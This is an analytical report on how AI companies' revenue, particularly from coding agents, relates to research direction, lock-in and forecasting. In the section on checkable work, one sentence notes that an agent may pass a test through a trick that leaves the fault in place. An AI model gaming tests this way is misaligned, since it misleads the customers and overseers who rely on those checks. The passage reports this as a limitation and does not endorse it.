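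OpenAI and Anthropic both sell partly through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep a share of the price. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for AI and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, records $80 of revenue. Either way, the company keeps $80, and American accounting rules allow both methods. The $70 billion figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's sales would be under Anthropic's method.

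The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.6 billion. Multiplying OpenAI's $6.7 billion by 70/50 gives about $9.4 billion, so Anthropic was probably still ahead, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

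Run rates can also mislead when growth changes quickly. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion. Their combined run rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. The piece gives You and Bye's own views, though they write for the research group Epoch AI.

A run rate of $65 billion is about $5.4 billion a month. If Anthropic earned that in July, it must have averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September to reach $17.0 billion for the quarter. Growth had therefore almost stopped by the time the $65 billion figure appeared. Quarterly revenue rose by 47 per cent, after rising by about 147 per cent in the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reported the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, when Anthropic updated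 its prospectus in November.

### Coding, chatbots and tokens

The most detailed estimates of what businesses buy come from a venture-capital firm, Menlo Ventures. Its report on AI in large companies, *2026* (2026), puts their spending on AI at $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Of this, $77.3 billion went on applications. Coding was the largest category at $34.0 billion, but businesses also spent $25.0 billion on chatbots. Spending on coding agents sold by the laboratories themselves grew from $1 billion to $24 billion.

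Menlo Ventures also reports that agents use 80 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Agents there use 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as people use directly. OpenRouter can count the traffic because it handles it.

Agents can use 80 per cent of the tokens while handling a much smaller share of requests. In the earlier pricing example, an ordinary answer takes 2,000 tokens and a long job takes 2 million. If four out of 1,000 requests were long agent jobs, they would use 8 million tokens and the other 996 requests would use about 2 million. Agents would then account for 80 per cent of the tokens and 0.4 per cent of the requests. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, who use agents more than other people do.

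The firm invests in Anthropic and was a lead investor in OpenRouter's 2025 funding round, so it gains if people believe that agents are taking over and that Anthropic leads the market. Its estimate for the labs' coding agents is at least plausible compared with the two companies' own revenue. The trend in tokens is probably more reliable than the level, because the same service counted tokens the same way throughout.

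### How much people leave to the agents

If customers pay for agents because agents work alone, they should be handing over whole jobs and leaving the agents to do them. Anthropic examined this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records of its own products. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped. The longest stretches grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

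New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had switched from approving every action in advance to watching for trouble. Among developers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions. Anthropic inferred this figure from the activity visible to it, which often did not include the customer's own checks.

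The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, separates automation from augmentation more directly. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations with the chat assistant were augmentation and 45 per cent were automation. Automation had been slightly ahead three months earlier. But in the index published in September 2025, 77 per cent of use through software that businesses had connected to Claude was automation.

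Since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, the business figure probably better reflects the uses that earn it money. Neither figure measures whether workers lost tasks, since a company might connect Claude to its software to translate documents that nobody would have translated before. Menlo Ventures estimates that 55 per cent of the increase in business spending on AI came from new budgets, and the rest from existing budgets for software or labour. If agents were mainly replacing staff, much more of the money should be coming from labour budgets.

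These measurements of autonomy also predate most of the 2026 growth, as does a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, in which 23 per cent of companies were expanding their use of an agent somewhere in the business and another 39 per cent were experimenting. At that time, people were paying for agents that worked for longer at a time with less supervision but were still some way from working unchecked.

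### OpenAI closes Sora

Revenue from agents could still be changing what laboratories build, and OpenAI's decision to close Sora is the clearest case. Sora made short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI released it as an app in September 2025, with a feed where people could post and watch the videos. In December Disney agreed to license characters to the service and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

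In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had to concentrate on coding and business customers and could not let "side quests" distract it. Simo called Anthropic's success a wake-up call, according to the Wall Street Journal. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Disney's investment did not go ahead. The Sora researchers turned to simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hopes will help robots learn practical tasks.

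That March, OpenAI still earned most of its revenue from consumers and did not expect business revenue to catch up until December. It gave up a consumer product because it hoped to earn the kind of money a rival was already earning. Expected revenue can therefore change what a laboratory builds before the money arrives, an effect that comparing past income with past research would miss.

OpenAI probably would not have closed Sora if video had sold as well as coding, so revenue did affect which of the two products it kept. But Sora's downloads had also fallen since the launch, and making videos takes a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI needed elsewhere. A company with plenty of chips might have kept a moderately popular app running.

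Closing Sora also did not favour one AI paradigm over another, because Sora, like the models behind Codex, was a neural network and ran on the same kind of chip. The research continued after the product closed, but shifted from making clips for a feed towards robots. OpenAI gave up a way of selling deep learning to consumers and whatever the researchers would have learned from the people who used it.

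### Whether capability came first

The case for the opposite view is that coding agents became useful before customers paid for them. You and Bye suggest that the agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They compare this with the jump in OpenAI's revenue after it released ChatGPT.

The order of events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this explanation.

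| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code as a preview |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5, and agent traffic on OpenRouter triples within a week |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's run rate reaches $9 billion, up from $1 billion a year earlier |
| February 2026 | After two more model releases, agents overtake people on OpenRouter |
| January to March 2026 | Anthropic's run rate more than triples |
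| March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's business revenue is ahead of its consumer revenue |

Claude Code had been available for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out, so a better model can explain why traffic tripled in a week, but the product alone cannot.

A sudden rise in sales does not require a sudden rise in ability. An agent that works through many steps has to get nearly all of them right. If it succeeds at each step with probability s, and a single failure ruins the job, it completes a job of n steps with probability:

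p = sⁿ

For a job of 50 steps, raising s from 98 to 99 per cent raises p from 36 to 61 per cent. Suppose the finished job is worth V = $50, each attempt costs c = $5 in AI charges, and a person's check of each attempt costs h = $20. The customer needs 1/p attempts on average, so the job is worth buying only if:

(c + h)/p < V, or p > (c + h)/V

Here p must exceed 25/50, or 50 per cent. One extra percentage point of reliability at each step turns the agent from a product that loses the customer money into one worth paying for. Many customers may reach that point within a few months of each other, and revenue then jumps.

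The third quarter of 2026 provides a second test, because Anthropic's growth slowed just as OpenAI's sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to Anthropic's models being weaker than their rivals for a period. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is lower in the summer, and customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model. Lower summer demand should have affected OpenAI too, so relative quality seems the better explanation.

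*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This is weaker support because customers move to new models as Anthropic releases them and retires old ones, and they might have spent nearly as much on the older versions if nothing better had appeared.

One reply to the claim that capability came first is that revenue may have led to the coding ability of Anthropic's agents, which then led to more revenue. Usage charges, which software developers usually pay, made up 83 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, so it had a commercial reason to make its models better at programming well before Opus 4.5.

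The second reply is that usage grew even without a new model. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the longest stretches of work lengthened fairly smoothly over several model releases. Better models alone would naturally have produced a series of jumps, but people were also learning how much they could leave to the agent. Some of the later revenue may therefore come from customers making better use of abilities that already existed.

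Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's revenue had come mainly from chat subscriptions, but it had a competitive coding agent by February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex helped agents overtake people on OpenRouter. The two companies had different customers but built much the same product within a few months of each other. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's particular revenue determined the direction of development, although OpenAI could see what Anthropic was selling and wanted the same customers.

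Laboratories also have reason to build coding agents to speed up their own research. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to make better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Under that plan, a good coding agent would be worth building even if nobody outside the company bought it. Gwern's argument that agents will win because they are more capable fits this motive better than it fits the sales figures.

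### Work that can be checked

It is especially hard to tell whether revenue led laboratories to build coding agents. Computers can check much of the work, which makes coding both easy to train on and easy to sell. For example, if an agent fixes an online shop that charges tax twice, a test can place an order and check the total.

In training, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One common method compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A company can repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to read the results.

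If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve, and as it improves, it can learn from slightly harder ones. A marketing plan can't be scored as easily. People can rate a plan highly because it sounds convincing, much as they did with flattering answers from ChatGPT.

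The customer benefits from the same tests. In the earlier example, paying a person to check each attempt cost $20, and the agent had to succeed more than half the time. If automatic tests reduce that cost to almost nothing, the agent needs to succeed in only about 10 per cent of attempts (5/50), because the customer can discard the failures and try again. For a 50-step task, this lowers the reliability needed at each step from 98.6 per cent to 95.5 per cent. An agent can therefore be worth buying for checkable work before it is good enough for other work.

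The calculation assumes that the tests catch every failure and that a failed attempt does no harm, but neither is always true. An agent may pass a test by a trick that leaves the fault in place, and customers who rely on the test will still pay for the work.

Menlo Ventures similarly says spending is concentrated on coding and chatbots because agents in those areas can act, learn how the work is done and verify the results. If this is right, coding ability and coding revenue may have grown for the same reason, without one causing the other.

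Mathematical proofs help separate the effect of revenue from the effect of checkability, because a computer can check them but few customers pay for them. Models have advanced very quickly in mathematics, which suggests that checkable results can drive progress without much revenue. Mathematics is not a perfect test, since laboratories also use it for publicity and to improve reasoning in general.

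The opposite case is work that customers would pay a lot for but that is hard to check, such as negotiating a contract or managing a team. If laboratories spent heavily on training for such work and progressed slowly, that would show that revenue can direct effort but cannot by itself produce the ability. Fast progress would suggest that revenue matters more than the supply of convenient tests.

### The compute feedback loop

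Whichever came first, better AI and revenue now support each other. Better AI earns revenue, which buys the computing power to make AI better still. This is part of what You and Bye call the compute feedback loop, which also includes the investment that revenue attracts.

The prospectus shows how quickly the loop strengthened. Anthropic measures its "compute efficiency", which is its revenue divided by its spending on computing power. Tully reports that this ratio was just under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so Anthropic spent more than $1.40 on computing for each dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, a ratio of about 2.1. That left more than 50 cents of each dollar of revenue for salaries, other expenses and further growth.

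In the next quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, and its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo. The company had shown that it could cover its computing costs, but not yet that it could do so while expanding as fast as it wanted.

Anthropic raises far more money from investors than it generates from its operations. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion. Its share offering could raise about $68.5 billion more, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion of that. All four sell chips or computing capacity, and Anthropic is a large customer, so some of their investment will return to them as sales. Revenue from agents helps mainly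 because such investors take it as evidence that the next round of spending will pay off.

Tully counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the October prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that amount, and the $441 billion it must pay equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. By November total commitments had reached $895.4 billion. A laboratory with fixed bills this large cannot easily set aside its best-selling product to spend several years on something with no customers, even if its researchers think the alternative is more promising.

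## Are other approaches to AI being shut out?

Anthropic's contracts limit what Anthropic can try, but they don't stop a university or a new company from trying something else. An approach is shut out if people who want to pursue it cannot get the colleagues, chips, software or money they need. If researchers neglect it because they think it unpromising, it is only unpopular. Counts of research papers mostly measure popularity, so to tell whether an approach is shut out, we also need to know how hard it is to switch to it.

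### How varied AI research is

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) examined 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. The researchers picked out those on AI and used a program to group words found in the same abstracts, which produced more than 550 usable topics.

They measured diversity in several ways. One measure adds up the squares of the topics' shares of all research:

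H = Σpᵢ²

Four equally common topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, H is 0.52, so a higher number means less diversity. Another measure, the Rao-Stirling index, also takes account of how different the topics are:

D = Σpᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, added up over every pair of topics

The distance dᵢⱼ is large when topics i and j rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose half of all papers are about translation and half are about speech recognition, and the distance between the two topics is 0.2. D is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the second half were instead about proving theorems, at a distance of 0.9 from translation, D would be 0.225.

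By both measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Deep learning widened the field at first, because people tried it on many new problems. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, changed more smoothly and levelled off at a different time. Other methods of choosing papers or finding topics gave broadly similar results, though diversity declined in some versions.

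Papers with at least one author employed by a company covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. They were more often about language, images, recommendation, advertising and running programs on GPUs, and less often about symbolic methods, health or ethics. The largest of these companies sold recommendation and advertising, so the pattern fits the idea that revenue influences research.

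The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published. Companies studied a narrower range of subjects by a statistically significant margin in only five of 18 versions of the comparison. Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities collaborate extensively with companies and may have picked up their interests, but universities and companies may simply have chosen the same subjects because they looked most promising. Papers involving companies also received about twice as many citations as others, even after allowing for subject and age.

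### What has changed since 2020

More recent data show further concentration. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the technical vocabulary of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that computer-science papers became steadily more alike, starting well before ChatGPT. They attribute this to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

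Computer science can become less varied even if AI research does not. If AI grows from 20 to 50 per cent of computer-science papers, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rises from 4 to 25 per cent. The average pair then has more words in common, even if AI papers differ from each other as much as before. Standard passages can also make papers look more alike. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent narrowing in biomedicine came from passages about licensing and authors' contributions.

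A topic's share can also fall while the number of papers on it grows. If a field's output triples and a topic's share halves, the topic still has 50 per cent more papers than before. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes something like this at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Language models rose from almost nothing to overtake reinforcement learning by 2025, but older subjects such as optimisation still had many papers.

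The number of papers on some topics did fall. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, and they included both classical statistical inference and the training of deep networks. The training of deep networks is part of deep learning itself, so much of the movement was between subjects within the same paradigm.

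### Who has the people and the computing power

Industry's lead in resources is much larger than its lead in publishing. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went to work in industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest models. The researchers used the number of weights in image-recognition models as a rough measure of computing power, and industry's models had on average 29 times as many weights as universities' models.

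The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has since fallen, from 77 per cent in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, to 62.75 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent over those two years. For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and about 77 went into industry in each year. The extra graduates mostly stayed in universities.

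There is no such recovery in leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities working together, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI chose the models by hand, partly for their performance, so the list favours organisations that can afford to build large models.

These figures show that universities can't compete at building the largest language models, but not that they can't work on anything else. In a Financial Times article excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many researchers had given up lines of work because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with industry. His main example was language models like GPT-4. Researchers who lack the resources to work on those have more reason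 to try methods that need less computing.

Ahmed also worries that companies set the benchmarks researchers use to judge new work. If a young researcher needs a good score on a company's benchmark to get a job, a cheap but unusual method is a risky choice. That would discourage alternatives even when anyone could afford to run them, much as ImageNet favoured methods that learn from large image collections.

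### What happens when a program changes chips

An unusual method may also need a different chip from the one its software supports. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues measured how much trouble this causes. They took three popular libraries of ready-made machine-learning functions and chose more than 60 functions from each, both common and rare. They then ran the libraries' own tests on an NVIDIA GPU and on Google's TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed some or all of their tests.

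| Library | Failures on the GPU | Failures on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

If a program used five randomly chosen PyTorch functions, the chance that all five had passed every test on the TPU would be only 5 or 6 per cent (0.56⁵). With JAX, which Google designed alongside the TPU, the chance would be 86 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, and a function that fails one test may still do what a particular program needs.

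Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both the GPU and the TPU, more than 80 per cent took over ten times as long on the TPU. Sorting a list took about 6,000 times as long, while a convolution, the basic operation of image-recognition networks, took only 1.5 times as long. Some tests finished in a fraction of a millisecond on the GPU, so a fixed delay in starting work on the TPU may explain part of the largest differences.

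PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed on the TPU about as often as the rest, although Mince and colleagues had expected them to work best because companies have most reason to support them. Moving software between chips was therefore difficult for everyone, including people doing ordinary deep learning, but a large company can pay engineers to fix the problem. JAX's results also suggest that, at least for standard calculations, the difficulty comes from how companies build and maintain their software rather than from fixed properties of the chips. The libraries have changed a lot since the tests, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date.

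### The advantage of being first

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued explicitly that the current paradigm will keep its lead. The company was planning how to make advanced AI safe and needed to know what kind of AI to prepare for. It argued that companies have already bought chips and built data centres for the current approach, that universities and employers have trained a large workforce in it, and that a new paradigm could not use the equipment or the workforce as efficiently.

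DeepMind also said that there is less reason to invest in rival approaches as long as the current one keeps improving. An unproven method is riskier and takes longer to produce returns, and switching would leave expensive equipment underused. It added that no mature alternative shows similar promise.

The first two steps resemble Arthur's model, in which each adoption makes the next more likely. The third step is weaker evidence than it seems, because if investors neglect rival approaches for the reasons DeepMind gives, few will mature whether or not the ideas behind them are good.

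DeepMind itself raised the objection that rising costs make cheaper methods more attractive. It cited an estimate that the cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold each year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, the cost would rise from $100 million to about $8 billion in five years. A method that needed a tenth of the computing would save $90 million at the start and over $7 billion at the end. DeepMind still expected most investment to stay with the current approach.

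Its definition of that approach is also very broad, covering any system that improves by using more computing and data for learning and search. The alternatives DeepMind named were computer copies of human minds and systems that barely learn. A company could move a long way from today's chatbots and still be following that approach.

### Investors who pay for something else

Several companies are now doing that with investors' money. The largest of these investments is in Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, the Paris company that Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta in 2025. In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, AMI announced a $1.03 billion funding round that valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) notes that LeCun oversaw the development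 of Meta's Llama language models. Investors were therefore funding a different approach led by someone who knew the leading one well.

AMI is building a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a physical setting and how an action would change the outcome. For example, the model might learn from video that a cup pushed over the edge of a table will fall, and a robot could use that prediction to decide where to put the cup. AMI trains its models mainly on visual data, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

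Other researchers are making similar moves. Louis Castricato had studied language models for more than seven years when he decided that only applications were left to work on, so he gave up his studies at Brown University to start Overworld, a world-model company (O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI scientist, founded World Labs in San Francisco. In June 2026, Amazon and the investment arms of NVIDIA and AMD took part in a €267 million funding round for another company, Odyssey ML (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026).

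None of this depends on having a product that sells. In September an AMI executive said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI could not have raised so much at that stage if revenue from today's products had closed off every other direction.

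However, these sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend. AMI's first round would have covered about 17 days of Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026. That is plenty for a method that shows its value in small experiments, but one that works well only at very large scale, as language models did, would need far more before anyone could judge it fairly.

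World models are also a limited test of lock-in, because the companies building them still use deep learning. If these companies succeed, NVIDIA, which also invested in AMI, can expect to sell them chips, and Amazon can rent them computers. Both have much less reason to support a method that needs neither the chips nor the rented computers. The investments are good evidence that researchers can leave language models, but not that they can leave neural networks or GPUs. OpenAI's Sora researchers made a similar move within deep learning.

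### Whether AI can write the missing software

Coding agents could also reduce the work of moving away from the usual chips. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how people increasingly set the goals and check the results while agents do more of the work in between. Many of the problems Mince and colleagues found were missing or slow software, which agents could write or improve.

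Writing kernels, the routines hand-tuned to run fast on chips, suits AI agents particularly well. The engineer usually has a slow version that gives the right answer, so the agent can run its own version on the same inputs, check that the results agree, and time both. Better kernels might have given capsule networks a fairer test.

Suppose a laboratory wants to try an idea on an unfamiliar chip and needs 200 new kernels. An engineer who spends two weeks on each would need about eight years. If an agent wrote them and the engineer spent a day checking each one, the job would take less than a year. These numbers are invented, but a saving of that size would make such a project feasible for a university group.

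The saving may be smaller for the ideas that need it most. Agents have probably learned from far more code for NVIDIA's chips than for any unusual design, so they may be better at writing for the chips everyone already uses. Schieferdecker also expects new path dependencies, because whoever controls the AI that produces software gains influence over what others can build. A laboratory developing an alternative to language models might have to pay to use one to write its programs.

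Software also can't change a chip's circuits, so better kernels alone would probably not let a GPU match Wan and colleagues' co-processor for logic and probability. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind suggest using AI to search for new chips and new algorithms together. They note that researchers have already designed a chip that replaces multiplication with table lookups and additions. They also call capital the "ultimate gatekeeper" of research, since an idea that needs a new kind of chip may never get past the design stage.

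### Which costs are likely to last

Software is the cost most likely to fall, because agents can do much of the work and check it automatically. A better system of any kind could also win customers quickly. Business spending shifted noticeably from Anthropic towards OpenAI within one quarter of 2026, and a company that wants its bugs fixed has little reason to care what kind of AI fixes them.

Expertise will probably take longer to replace. LeCun and Castricato could change direction because much of what they knew still applied to world models. Someone who wanted to build a large symbolic system today would find few people who had built one, and training more would take years. Universities now keep more of their AI graduates, so they could supply these people, but only if the graduates expect to find work.

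Chips are the most durable obstacle. AI may shorten the slow and expensive work of designing a chip, but someone still has to manufacture it. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A newcomer with a small order has to compete for TSMC's factories with NVIDIA, whose chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The hundreds of billions of dollars that laboratories have promised to spend on computing add to this advantage. If demand for language models disappointed, their owners would have spare chips and might rent them out cheaply, which would help world models and other kinds of neural network that can use the same chips. A method that needed a different chip would be worse off, because only its rivals' computing would have become cheaper.

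## Can the next direction be forecast from revenue?

A laboratory that signs hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts is betting on what kind of AI will sell years from now. How well anyone can forecast this depends partly on when they try. If early leads tend to grow, as in Arthur's model, the first few choices are weak evidence of the final outcome, and later ones are much stronger.

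### Drawing balls from an urn

Pólya's urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour and repeats. Each draw could stand for a research group choosing a paradigm, and the extra ball for the software and experience that make the same choice more likely next time.

The first ball is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws every number of reds from 0 to 100 has the same chance. The share of red eventually settles, but before the first draw any long-run share is as likely as any other.

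Once the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the expected long-run share of red, m, and its standard deviation, σ, are:

m = r/(r + b)

σ = √(m(1 − m)/(r + b + 1))

If 80 of the first 100 draws are red, the urn holds 81 red balls and 21 blue, so m is 0.79 and σ is 0.04.

| Draws so far | Red draws | Expected long-run share of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
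| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

After 100 draws, a forecaster can do well by assuming that the share will stay roughly where it is, but before the first draw, even one who knows the rules perfectly can only guess.

Even a late forecast can fail if a new colour is added to the urn. If someone adds one green ball after 100 draws, green's expected long-run share is 1/103, or about 1 per cent. If a funder adds 100 green balls at once, the expected share is about half. If a single green ball represents a better technology, so that each green draw adds two green balls instead of one, green will eventually fill almost the whole urn, but it will usually need more than 10,000 draws to reach half. After the first 1,000 draws it would typically have less than a tenth, and a forecaster who only counted balls would probably dismiss it.

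Deep learning is now so well established that it is fairly safe to predict most AI will still use neural networks in three years. Agents have sold in large amounts for only about a year, so the eventual balance between agents that work alone and tools that people supervise is much harder to predict.

### Early predictions about tools and agents

Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler gave no dates or probabilities, so it is only possible to judge whether they had the direction right.

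In 2012, Karnofsky thought advanced AI would be a tool by default. That described the products of the next ten years well, including the first version of ChatGPT, but it describes 2026 poorly, because the leading laboratories now build and promote agents. His main argument, though, was that tools were possible and safer, a claim that sales figures cannot disprove.

Gwern's 2016 prediction that competition would favour agents looks better, but anyone who had invested because of it would have waited about nine years for large sales of agents. The first AI system to win a mass market was a chat assistant, whose model had learned mostly by predicting text rather than by acting. Businesses still spend heavily on chatbots, so agents have not displaced them.

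Drexler expected in 2019 that AI would take the form of many narrow services. Companies instead sell a few general models for almost everything, which counts against his forecast. He was more accurate about how people would use AI, because they still give most agents a limited task, and the agents stop when they finish it.

### Forecasts with numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) makes claims that are much easier to check. It describes a scenario for how AI might develop over the following years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

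*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would be able to order a burrito but would struggle to find users, while coding agents would begin to work more like employees. The agents would often be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters judged most of this correct. They had expected more people to give agents instructions through workplace chat programs, and the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap seemed to be two months at most. They were grading their own predictions, and verdicts such as "fairly accurate" are imprecise enough to allow some generous grading.

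When the scenario came out, laboratories' own needs were a better guide to what they would build next than their income was. Claude Code had been available as a preview for little more than a month, so the forecasters could not have learned from its sales that coding agents would do so well. They reasoned instead that laboratories would want AI that speeds up AI research so they could beat their rivals.

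Forecasts of revenue itself have mostly been too low. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Many of them worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly, yet their median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI was about half the actual figure. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares later forecasts with the results, including OpenAI's own expectations and predictions by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

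| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 421 people: run rate of three laboratories, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's run rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
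| Todd: the same | $225 billion | About $120 billion in September |
| OpenAI: business revenue catches up with consumer revenue | End of 2026 | By August 2026 |
| OpenAI: advertising revenue in 2026 | $2.5 billion | Probably under $1.7 billion |

The $120 billion is the sum of OpenAI's corrected run rate of $50 billion and about $70 billion for Anthropic, which is its average monthly revenue in August and September multiplied by 12. That total would have to nearly double by the end of December to reach Todd's median forecast.

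Part of the error in the 2025 survey came from old data. The organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true year-end total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting point would give $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for about 40 per cent of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than the forecast implied, by nearly fivefold.

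The same people were nearly right about several tests of AI ability. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. Similarly, revenue in 2025 ran slightly ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, but the scenario's numerical measures as a whole moved at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent by the middle of the year on one test of fixing real software faults, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. Anyone using revenue to estimate progress would have thought the scenario was on schedule.

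OpenAI misjudged which of its products would grow, even though it knew far more about its business than any outsider. IT之家 reports that business revenue grew much faster than the company expected, but that its advertising target was too high.

### Following the money in 1986, 2013 and 2024

One simple forecasting rule is that whatever earns the most now will shape what comes next. The table applies this rule to three years, each shortly before AI changed direction.

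| Year | Where the money was | Method or product the rule picks | What rose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Expert systems and Lisp machines | Symbolic AI | Statistical methods, then neural networks |
| 2013 | Search advertising | Single-layer models of clicks | Deep learning |
| 2024 | Chat subscriptions | Better chat assistants | Coding agents |

The rule fails in each of these years, though in 2024 it would have picked the right paradigm. These years are an unfair test, because most years had no such dramatic change. From 2016 to 2023, for example, a forecast of deep learning would have been correct every year. The rule is usually right but misses new directions, just as a late forecast from the urn fails when someone adds a new colour.

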